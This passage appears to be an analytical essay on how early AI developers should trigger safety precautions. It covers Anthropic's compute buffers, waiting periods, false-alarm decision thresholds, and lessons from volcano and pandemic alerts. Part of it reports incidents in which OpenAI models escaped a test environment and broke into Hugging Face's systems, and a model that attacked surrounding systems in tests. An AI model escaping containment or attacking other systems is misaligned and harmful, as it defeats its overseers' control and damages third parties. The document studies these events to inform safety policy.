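| | At 9-fold annual growth | At double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sixfold buffer | 10 months | 5 months |
| Fourfold growth between tests | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Remaining 1.5-fold growth | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

How long the buffer lasts also depends on the choice of baseline. At the 35-fold annual growth that Anthropic used in 2025, the whole buffer would last six months at normal speed.

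Anthropic also required a test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. At 9-fold annual growth, effective compute rises only 1.7-fold in three months, so the three-month test would usually come due before the fourfold one. Once progress passed about 2.5 times normal speed, effective compute would grow fourfold in less than three months, and tests would become more frequent. A fixed calendar interval does not shorten when progress speeds up, so a six-month gap between risk reports contains six months of baseline progress at normal speed and 12 months of it at double speed.

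Ten months is shorter than any margin in the worked example, but the 2023 buffer had less to cover. Anthropic promised that if a test triggered too early, it would pause training until the next level of safeguards was ready. The buffer therefore only had to last until Anthropic detected the problem, because the pause would keep the model below the danger point while the safeguards were built. Anthropic's current policy promises a delay only in certain competitive situations, so in others the margin may also have to cover the time it takes to build safeguards.

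The buffer also limited false alarms. If Anthropic found that a test had been triggered with more than a sixfold gap remaining, and that the model was not close to posing the feared risks, it could call the test too conservative and write a new one. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic anticipated that higher levels might need a larger buffer, or a test at every doubling of effective compute.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, saying that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to predict the right buffer with confidence. Its review had found that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish a sixfold gap, so staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later. Under the new policy, it would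 informally estimate how much models would improve before the next round of tests and leave some headroom for improvements after testing, which it said were very difficult to estimate.

Anthropic had good reason to doubt the number, because a test score does not show how much more computation it would take to make a failing model dangerous, and a precise figure can give false comfort. But a developer that keeps training between tests is relying on some margin whether or not it publishes one. If it does publish a figure, outsiders can at least work out that doubling the rate of progress halves the time before the margin runs out. Reactor operators use a pessimistic bound when data is sparse, and doing the same here seems better than having no figure.

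### What the EU code requires

Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to including a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but the code leaves the size of the margin to the developer. The margin must suit the risk and allow for uncertainty about the model, the assessment and the safeguards. The code's examples of this uncertainty include capabilities that improve after an assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people circumvent.

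The integral measures improvement after an assessment, and the error allowance should account for weak tests. The formula has no term for safeguards that fail, because it assumes that safeguards work as soon as they are in place. A developer could add time for repairs. In the accelerating example, two extra months at the end would add almost 11 months to the margin.

Signatories must also estimate when they will first develop a model beyond the highest risk tier they have already reached. A regulator could compare that date with the developer's response time to check whether the precautions will be ready. But the code does not specify a unit or a method for the margin, so two companies with the same model could both claim to comply, one with a margin of three months and the other with two years.

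### When no trigger is early enough

The forecasts in the previous section imply that 16 to 40 months of baseline progress separate doubled progress from full replacement. A trigger at doubled progress would therefore give enough warning in some cases but not others:

| Baseline progress left when speed doubles | Time until full replacement at constant double speed | Time if speed keeps rising as in the example | Is a 12-month response fast enough? |
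|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 8 months | 6 months | No, it finishes 4 to 6 months late |
| 40 months | 20 months | 12 months | Yes, but with almost nothing to spare if progress accelerates |

Neither row includes measurement error. The shortage is also worse if the danger point comes before full replacement, as it would if the main threat were a misaligned model that staff already rely on.

One remedy is a lower trigger. If 16 months of progress remained at the doubling and speed was rising as in the example, the trigger would have to fire almost six months before the doubling, when AI was progressing at about 1.3 times its normal speed. A measurement with the same relative uncertainty as METR's could not reliably detect that speedup, because its range would run from slightly below normal speed to almost double. A work-based trigger, such as Anthropic's old checkpoint for software tasks,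 might be easier to apply at that stage.

Lowering the trigger doesn't help a developer that has already passed the point where the trigger should have fired. If the pace of progress has doubled and 16 months of baseline progress remain before the danger point, the developer will get there in 8 months. If its response takes a year, no trigger can fire early enough, so the developer has to have its precautions ready beforehand or slow its progress.

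To have precautions ready, a developer must start building them based on a forecast, so that the trigger only activates them. In the 16-month case, assessment and decision take four months. That leaves four months to put precautions in place if progress stays at double speed, or two if it accelerates. In that time, a developer could probably activate monitoring it had already built and tested, but it would be too late to start designing a data centre to resist state attackers. Anthropic began work on its ASL-3 precautions when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them.

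Temporary measures can also shorten the response time. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to move a model's weights to an isolated, single-purpose network if full ASL-3 security was not ready, or to fall back on a less capable model in a risky domain. If no adequate temporary measure existed, the company would withdraw the model from use or, for a security problem, delete the weights. Deletion is quick, but a developer may be reluctant to delete a model that was very expensive to train.

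The alternative is for developers to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would include a speed limit on AI improving AI. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

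Researchers can keep working with the previous model during a 90-day wait, so the wait does not add 90 days for every new model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. A 14-day wait would cause a delay of about two weeks. Lifland also estimates that postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay a superhuman AI researcher by only two or three days, but thinks this is a slight underestimate.

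Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, as Lifland did, so the two analyses do not independently confirm each other. Gould and Bostock contrast their result with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

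In the 16-month case, where precautions are four to six months late, a two-month delay would make up a third to a half of the shortfall. These delay estimates leave out another benefit of a waiting period. If the developer tests each new model during the wait, it no longer loses three months to the gap between assessments, and it can make its decision before the model has sped up any research. That leaves only the eight months of construction, during which research at a constant double speed makes 16 months of progress. The precautions would then be ready just in time, with no margin for error.

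For that to work, the wait has to be long enough for the tests and the decision. Sixty days would cover the month that Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for them, but 14 days would not, and outside reviewers currently get 30 days for their review alone. The amount of testing may also grow. annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes a minimum that starts at 10 days and could rise to 90, because some problems are hard to find quickly, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or a task runs for a long time. The period would start when the developer filed a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, which would make it harder to test one version and use another.

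A much longer wait could also give the developer time to build its precautions. The post by annawang cites an AI Futures Project idea that only AI systems trained at least nine months ago should assist with AI research. The developer in the example needs nine months to decide and put its precautions in place, so it could finish both before the new model did any research. The wait would not protect against theft, because attackers could steal the model as soon as it existed. It would also keep the developer from using its best model in its own research for most of a year, and a rival that did not wait could pull ahead in that time.

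## What lower triggers cost in false alarms

A developer that lowers its trigger to gain time has to accept more needless responses. How many it should accept depends on how the burden of each one compares with the harm that a timely response prevents.

### Errors of measurement and errors of prediction

Measurement error can set off a trigger too early. If AI progress is running at 1.5 times its normal speed but a developer's tests put it at double, a trigger set at doubled progress will fire even though progress hasn't reached that level. METR's wide range for Anthropic shows how easily this could happen.

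Now suppose that progress really has doubled. The developer spends 12 months on precautions, but the speed-up fades and full replacement turns out to be 34 months away. The tests correctly detected the speed-up, but the alarm was still false because the danger did not follow in the period the precautions were meant to cover.

Better tests reduce only measurement errors. To reduce prediction errors, the developer has to find a better sign of the coming danger, or move the trigger closer to the danger and accept more misses. A measurement error can also turn out to be harmless, because a trigger that fires by mistake a year before a real danger still gives a year's warning.

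It is often hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false, as volcano observatories and health agencies also find. If a developer tightens its security and nobody steals the model, the security may have prevented a theft, or nobody may have been trying to steal it.

### The probability at which to act

Doctors face a similar choice when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease and the treatment has side effects. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how likely the disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to respond to a possible danger. Let *p* be the probability that the danger arrives in the period covered, *C* the cost of a needless response, and *L* the net loss that a timely response prevents, after subtracting the response's own cost. On average, acting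 is better than waiting when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *C* is 1 and *L* is 50, the developer should act when the probability is above 1/51, or about 2%. At exactly that probability, it would respond needlessly 50 times for every real danger and break even.

A developer may not weigh *C* and *L* this way, because it bears most of *C* itself while other people would suffer most of *L*. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds to the medical formula a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. The equivalent for a developer is how much it counts harm to others. If it counts that harm at a tenth of its full value, *L* falls to 5 and the developer will wait until the probability reaches about 17%.

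Pauker and Kassirer also identified a middle range of probabilities in which a doctor should run another test before deciding. For AI, another test makes sense only if its result could change the decision and will arrive before the decision is due.

### Comparing a low trigger with a high one

Suppose there is a 10% chance of danger in the period covered. A low trigger fires in time for 95% of dangers, but also in 30% of safe cases. A high trigger fires in time for 60% of dangers and in only 5% of safe cases. These figures are illustrative, since no developer has enough experience to measure them. In 1,000 such cases, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe:

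| | Low trigger | High trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught in time | 95 | 60 |
| Dangers missed | 5 | 40 |
| False alarms | 270 | 45 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 26% | 57% |
| Total cost, if a miss costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1 | 520 | 2,045 |

About three in four of the low trigger's alarms are false, but its total loss is only a quarter of the high trigger's. It prevents 35 more misses, which at 50 per miss avoids a loss of 1,750, but it raises 225 more false alarms. The low trigger is therefore the better choice as long as each false alarm adds a loss of less than 1,750 / 225 ≈ 7.8.

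The 26% figure slightly overstates the benefit of lowering the trigger. Moving from the high trigger to the low one adds 260 alarms, of which 35, or about 13%, are right. This 13% is the figure to compare with *C* / (*C* + *L*), and the two are equal when a false alarm costs 7.8.

The result also depends heavily on how likely the danger was to begin with:

| Chance of danger in the period | Share of the low trigger's alarms that are right | The low trigger is better until a false alarm costs |
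|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.7 |
| 10% | 26% | 7.8 |
| 30% | 58% | 30 |

At a 1% chance of danger, the high trigger is better even if a false alarm does only 1 unit of harm. Once AI progress has doubled, the chance is probably well above 10%. The earlier estimate put full replacement 6 to 24 months after that point, and the danger could come sooner.

This assumes that the response works. If it prevented only a fifth of the harm, perhaps because the safeguards were weak, the low trigger would be better only if a false alarm cost less than about 1.6. An early trigger is less useful to a developer that has no good plan for responding to it.

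### What a needless response costs

No developer has published a figure for *C*, but their responses to dangers in biology and cybersecurity show what it includes, most visibly delay. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, a model with advanced hacking skills, in summer 2026. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted its large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold. Liu (刘, 2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected new models soon but said the pause would affect later releases.

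A pause can delay safety research too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of OpenAI's workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI prioritized moving its safety and alignment work, which suggests that some of it was paused too. A pause meant to let safety research catch up may therefore slow it at first.

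OpenAI's new monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If a company monitored half of its computing this way, its total computing bill would rise by about 10%. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the monitoring.

Security takes up staff time as well as money. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards include more than 100 security controls, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gives his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the policy led Anthropic to build much stronger defences against "jailbreaks", which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. This required integrating filters into production systems, handling complaints and requests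 for exemptions, and getting help from busy people across the company. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and worries that the focus on preventing theft of model weights led Anthropic to neglect many small, dull security improvements. If so, a needless response also keeps staff from more useful work.

False alarms also burden customers. Anthropic's filters occasionally block legitimate questions. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra might slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defense. It also limited access for advanced cybersecurity to a small group of testers at first. Restrictions like these could reduce safety by leaving some systems more exposed to attack.

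The harm from losing ground to rivals is harder to measure. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion, and that some OpenAI investors were disappointed. The training pause came later, so it cannot explain those results. But losing a month will probably hurt a company already under pressure to catch up more than one with a comfortable lead.

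False alarms may also teach staff to stop taking alarms seriously, though there is little public evidence on how often this happens at AI companies. In the worked comparison, if staff ignored more than about 37% of the low trigger's alarms, whether real or false, the low trigger would prevent fewer dangers than the high one. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes an OpenAI rule that makes alarms harder to ignore. When the monitoring system raises an alert during a training run or evaluation, staff must pause the work unless they can determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is sensible when a pause delays training by a few hours, but it could also encourage tired staff to call an alert false too quickly.

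A threshold that looks low on paper can be higher in practice, because people have a reason to avoid declaring it crossed when the required response is burdensome enough. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, because crossing the next thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down. He thinks Anthropic made no unreasonable decisions as a result, but he was involved in the decisions. GovAI also notes that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold.

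A company can also relieve the pressure by changing the response that a threshold triggers. On 14 May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives reasons for this, including that few employees could steal a model. The change made the standard easier to meet, whether or not that was a motive.

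### Should one developer pause alone?

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the world could become less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns.

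If Anthropic is right, *C* includes more than lost sales. Suppose a timely pause reduces the chance of catastrophe by 50 percentage points when the danger is real, while a needless pause increases it by 2 points by helping careless rivals. The developer should then pause when the probability of danger exceeds 2 / (2 + 50), or about 4%. If a needless pause increases the chance of catastrophe by 10 points, this threshold rises to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show that Anthropic's argument can raise the probability of danger needed to justify pausing alone without ruling it out.

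A pause might also persuade governments and rivals to act. Karnofsky doubts this because of a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high. Karnofsky expects this period to be long and most people to see a pause during it as crying wolf. Some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity, and it might help them raise money and recruit staff. A company that stays in front could also be more credible when proposing that everyone slow down, because it would not be asking for help to catch up.

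GovAI argues the opposite about signalling. Because a pause is expensive, it would be a credible sign that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and it could prompt others to deal with the collective problem. Publicly reporting high risk while carrying on would not have the same effect. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and thinks Anthropic should push harder for regulation if collective action is the real obstacle. Overall, though, it accepts that the collective problem is real and prefers an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

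Some commenters on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* object that Anthropic treats political will as outside its control. One wants Anthropic to say publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. Another commenter defends the company, arguing that it already encourages regulation by publishing risk reports, recommending industry-wide safeguards and inviting outside review. These steps may help, but they attract much less public attention than a company stopping training would.

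Karnofsky rules out committing in advance to a unilateral pause, but he does not rule out pausing alone in some future situation. Anthropic likewise says it would "strongly consider" a pause even where its formal commitments do not require one. This leaves the company free to respond to circumstances, but outsiders have little basis for predicting when it would pause.

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 was a small test of these arguments. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its work, while Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. As Karnofsky would have expected, no rival immediately followed OpenAI. Within a month, however, Altman had talked at a staff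 meeting about coordinating a pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Amodei called for slower progress that September.

A company that pauses alone does not always end up isolated. But the Hugging Face breach probably did more than the pause to change people's minds, and two weeks was too short to show whether rivals would pull ahead. The harms Anthropic fears would come mainly from a pause of many months.

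### Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

In a precautionary activation, a developer puts safeguards in place without having decided that a model has crossed the threshold. This effectively lowers the trigger, because the developer acts on a possibility it would otherwise have investigated further. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this for thresholds outside AI research.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It was concerned that the model might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and Opus 4 had done clearly better than the previous model on the key tests. The safeguards' filters added what Anthropic called "moderate" computing costs. In February 2026, Anthropic described the overall cost of ASL-3 to the company as reasonable but gave no total.

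It is still unclear whether this was a false alarm. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. Anthropic describes the results of its additional research, including an extensive laboratory trial, as ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it cannot make a strong case that they are safe, but passing does not show that they are dangerous. Pauker and Kassirer's extra test is least useful in this situation, because longer studies take so much time that more powerful models are available before the results come in.

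Even if Opus 4 did not need the safeguards, later models may have. In that case, most of the work was early rather than wasted, and only running the safeguards in the meantime was unnecessary. Anthropic originally said it might remove them if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but its current policy commits it to maintaining or improving them for models with this capability. If the safeguards are unnecessary, the cost of the false alarm will keep growing.

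OpenAI resolved its case much faster. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of evaluation, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

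By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, so the August decision was not a measurement error. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack that took control of the host computer. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, with extra monitoring that came at a "significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face breach, so the determination was only one reason for the delay.

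It is less certain whether serious harm would have followed without the safeguards. In tests modelled on the breach, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol model tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time when its normal safeguards were off, while Astra never did. That is an encouraging sign about Astra's own behaviour, but it does not show what hackers could have done with Astra.

The alarm may even have come too late. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, quotes several experts who thought the models in the Hugging Face breach already met the definition of Critical, though OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. One of the experts, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, conceded that this was open to dispute, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and the breach may not have involved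 the most severe kind. If the experts were right, a model had crossed the threshold and broken into another company before OpenAI raised the alarm, so the case is closer to a miss than a false alarm.

Both companies could act on a possibility because they mostly knew how to build the precautions. For highly automated AI research, Anthropic's old policy called for security that could stop states from stealing a model, but Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting models so much that it had a similar effect. If a needless response did 25 units of harm instead of 1, with *L* still at 50, the probability at which to act would rise from 2% to 33%. A danger that a developer merely cannot rule out would often be less likely than that, so a very low trigger makes sense for monitoring or better access controls but is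 much harder to justify for a long halt.

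## What volcano and pandemic alerts show about early warnings

Volcano observatories and health agencies have raised alarms on uncertain evidence for decades, sometimes too late and sometimes for threats that proved smaller than feared. Observatories have mostly been late. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an influenza pandemic promptly in 2009, but the virus turned out to be mild and governments were left with tens of millions of unused vaccine doses.

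### Four levels for a volcano

The US Geological Survey (USGS) grades its volcanoes on four levels, which USGS (2006) defines by what the volcano is doing:

| Level | State of the volcano |
|---|---|
| Normal | Typical background activity, with no eruption |
| Advisory | Unrest above the known background level |
| Watch | Escalating unrest with a greater chance of eruption, at an uncertain time; or an eruption that poses limited hazards |
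| Warning | A hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected |

Rising magma cracks rock, pushes up the ground and releases gas, so observatories monitor earthquakes, changes in the volcano's shape and gas emissions. According to the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *New alert system for volcanic activity*, staff also consider each volcano's known history and potential hazards, so the same burst of earthquakes could justify different alert levels at different volcanoes.

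These definitions contain no instruction to evacuate. Some scales in other countries include recommended actions, such as closing off an area, and some include an estimate of the time left before an eruption.

### How often the alerts come in time

Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, compared alert levels with the start dates of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. For each eruption, they looked at how the level had changed from 30 days beforehand:

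| What the observatory did | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the level in steps until it was suitably high ("timely") | 10 | 5% |
| Raised the level, but not far enough ("almost") | 28 | 14% |
| Raised the level, then lowered it before the eruption ("premature") | 5 | 3% |
| Raised the level only after the eruption began ("too late") | 76 | 39% |
| Never raised the level ("missed") | 75 | 39% |

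Observatories anticipated only about one eruption in five, even counting the "almost" cases as successes. The rate was low partly because 154 of the eruptions were small, and small eruptions can begin with a puff of ash or steam and almost no earlier signs. For larger eruptions, the rate was about 30%. Better instruments also seem to help. The rate was 14% at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby and 43% at those with three or four seismometers and better gas and ground measurements.

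About 58 alerts, a third of the total, came during unrest that led to no eruption within 30 days. But the total includes alerts that observatories issued after an eruption had started, which could hardly be false alarms. Of the roughly 100 alerts issued in advance, nearly six in ten were not followed by an eruption in that time. Winson and colleagues count these as appropriate because the volcano really was restless. The observatories measured the unrest correctly but were wrong to expect an eruption.

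The paper recommends that observatories raise alerts more readily, on the grounds that missed and late alerts far outnumber premature ones. This comparison slightly overstates the case because it counts the five premature alerts but not the 58 alerts with no eruption. The 151 missed or late alerts still suggest that observatories were reluctant to raise the alarm. Whether they were too reluctant depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and many small eruptions on remote volcanoes hurt nobody.

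### Guadeloupe, Nevado del Ruiz and Pinatubo

La Soufrière, on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, exploded unexpectedly on 8 July 1976 after a year of increasing earthquakes. Scientists disagreed about whether magma was rising, which could lead to a devastating blast, or the explosions came only from heated underground water. In mid-July the volcanologist Haroun Tazieff announced that the population was not at risk and left the island, according to Beauducel (2008). Then a report of fresh volcanic glass in the ash suggested that magma was close to the surface.

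The report was wrong, but on 15 August the authorities ordered about 70,000 people to leave. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) reports that people stayed away for four to six months. The volcano produced 26 explosions of old ash and rock over nine months, but the feared eruption never came and nobody died. Estimates put the cost at 60% of Guadeloupe's annual GDP per head, not counting uninsured belongings and livestock.

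Ordering the evacuation was still probably reasonable. A later analysis combined the evidence available at the time with experts' judgements, and estimated that on 31 August there was about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption and a 50% chance of no eruption. Under the decision rule for false alarms, a 40% chance justifies evacuating if a needless evacuation does less than two-thirds of the harm that a timely one prevents. Waiting for clearer signs of danger was also risky, because a full evacuation took three days, as Beauducel notes, and nobody knew whether such signs would appear three days before a blast.

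Nine years later, officials in Colombia made the opposite choice. Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano, had shown clear signs of unrest since November 1984, including earthquakes and small explosions. Scientists recognised that an eruption could melt the ice and send mudflows into several towns, but they could not predict when it would happen. The hazard map came late, and the government acted slowly and was unwilling to bear the cost of an early evacuation or risk a false alarm.

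*Deadly Lahars from Nevado del Ruiz, Colombia* records that the volcano erupted at 9:08 p.m. on 13 November 1985. Mudflows reached the town of Armero about two and a half hours later, and the disaster killed about 23,000 people. Officials had planned to review the town's emergency plan two days after the eruption. They had ample time to act, since the first signs had come a year earlier, but they waited for more precision than the science could provide.

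Pinatubo, in the Philippines, had not erupted for about 500 years when it showed signs of activity in 1991. USGS's *FIRE and MUD* describes forecasts as highly uncertain because there was little earlier data, and some residents did not believe that Pinatubo was a volcano at all. Philippine and American scientists installed instruments and created a five-level alert scale to communicate more easily with officials. They raised the alert to level 3 on 5 June (eruption possible within two weeks), to level 4 on 7 June (eruption possible within 24 hours) and to level 5 by 9 June (eruption in progress). Officials widened the evacuation zone in stages, from 10 kilometres around the summit to 40.

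More than 75,000 people had left by Pinatubo's main eruption on 15 June, including about 18,000 American service members and their dependents, according to USGS. The volcano threatened a million people and killed a few hundred, and later mudflows killed more. USGS's *Evacuees seek refuge* credits the forecast with saving more than 5,000 lives and $250 million in property, while Live Science's *Pinatubo* says it saved 20,000 lives or more. The property savings alone were many times the cost of the forecasts and evacuations, according to USGS's *Benefits of volcano monitoring far outweigh costs*.

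The staged alerts helped because the first evacuations moved relatively few people and the larger ones came as the evidence grew. But the scientists were also lucky. One of them told Live Science that the pace of activity was "just about right for people to react to it". The middle alert levels would have been useless if Pinatubo had gone from quiet to eruption in a day, and evacuees might have started going home if the unrest had lasted for months.

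### Six phases that measured spread

WHO used to divide the approach of an influenza pandemic into six phases, described in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review of the British response. In phase 1, no animal influenza virus was known to infect people. In phase 2, one had infected people, and in phase 3 it had caused scattered cases or small clusters. Phase 4 required person-to-person transmission that could sustain community outbreaks. Phase 5 meant such outbreaks in at least two countries in one region of the world, and phase 6 meant they had reached a second region.

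The scale did not account for how ill people became, so a virus could reach the top by spreading widely, even if most people recovered within a week.

That is roughly what happened in 2009 with H1N1, or swine flu. WHO declared phase 4 on 27 April, phase 5 within days, and phase 6 on 11 June, when 74 countries had confirmed cases. Britain had expected to convene its central crisis committee at phase 4. Officials instead met on 26 April, the day before WHO declared it, because reports from Mexico already worried them, according to the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the government's emergency planning office.

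*The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, says that several European governments had signed vaccine contracts, called "sleeping contracts", that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Much of the vaccine went unused. France had ordered enough for its whole population of about 60 million, but Time reported that it had used 5 million doses and wanted to cancel 50 million. The British response cost £1.2 billion, and just over 20 million doses were left over in England, according to The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*.

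The early declaration was only part of the reason for the surplus. CIDRAP News' *Health officials, experts reject 'false pandemic' charges* (2010) also cites weak demand as the outbreak declined and the discovery that one dose was enough, when many governments had planned for two. A country that had ordered two doses per person would have had half its order left over even if everyone had been vaccinated.

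Flynn accused WHO and European governments of wasting public money, frightening people without good reason and hiding possible ties between advisers and drug companies. His report cites experts who believed WHO had removed severity from its criteria shortly before the declaration. WHO denied changing the definition.

A review committee that WHO convened examined these charges in *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). It found no evidence of malfeasance or commercial influence, and concluded that WHO had waited to declare phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. But it faulted WHO for saying on its website that pandemics cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", when the official definition concerned only spread, and for then changing the text without notice. WHO had also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret, which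 fed the suspicion. Five of those advisers and one expert assisting them had declared potential conflicts of interest.

The committee called the six phases "needlessly complex", with more phases than distinct responses. It suggested using three phases and measuring severity separately. The Health Protection Agency (HPA) also complained that Britain's plans took too little account of severity and had no triggers for stopping an action once it had begun.

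Waiting for firm data on severity would have delayed countries' vaccine orders. WHO's committee judged that severity remained very uncertain beyond the date by which countries had to order. A trigger based on early evidence of severity might have fired anyway, since 58 of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died.

British planners also relied on a "reasonable worst case". Hine criticises the phrase because each assumption was a reasonable worst case on its own, but the scenario became less likely as the assumptions were combined. An AI developer that takes a pessimistic figure for every part of its margin could make the same mistake. Reactor engineers partly avoid it by combining independent errors as the square root of the sum of their squares.

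### International emergencies since 2009

WHO can also declare a "public health emergency of international concern" for any disease, under regulations in force since 2007. The term covers an extraordinary event that threatens other countries by spreading across borders and may need a coordinated response. WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an emergency, with advice from a committee of outside experts. The 2009 influenza pandemic was the first such emergency. In 2013, WHO replaced the six influenza phases with a simpler scheme and told countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments rather than the global phase.

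The next alarm about a fast-growing epidemic came late. WHO reported an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, four and a half months later, when almost 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. In June, WHO officials discussed a declaration but held back, partly because they feared harming the affected countries' economies. The criticism over swine flu may also have made them cautious, though that is hard to establish.

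WHO acted much more quickly on Covid-19. Its committee could not agree at its meeting on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China. Yet many governments did little during February. They responded more forcefully around 11 March, when the director-general called the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal meaning in the regulations. The committee's disagreement delayed the declaration by a week, and almost six more weeks passed before the word "pandemic" caught people's attention.

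In 2024, countries amended the regulations to add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect for most of them in September 2025. It applies to an infectious disease that needs rapid international action and that either has spread widely, overwhelmed health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The definition covers consequences as well as spread, and WHO can act on a forecast, as Anthropic can with its doubling trigger.

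### Do false alarms make people ignore the next one?

None of these cases shows people ignoring a real danger because of an earlier false alarm. The best evidence of lasting damage comes from Guadeloupe, where some people still think the evacuation was unnecessary, and many believe that much of the risk assessment was exaggerated for political reasons. But the false alarm was only one cause of the bitterness. The government already wanted to move banana exports away from Basse-Terre, the capital, and the evacuation reinforced that policy and helped ruin the town's economy. Scientists had also contradicted each other loudly in public. A shorter evacuation with a clearer explanation might have damaged trust much less.

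Flynn feared that swine flu would leave people less willing to follow advice in the next, possibly worse, pandemic. The slow response to Covid-19 is weak evidence for this prediction, because governments had many other reasons to hesitate.

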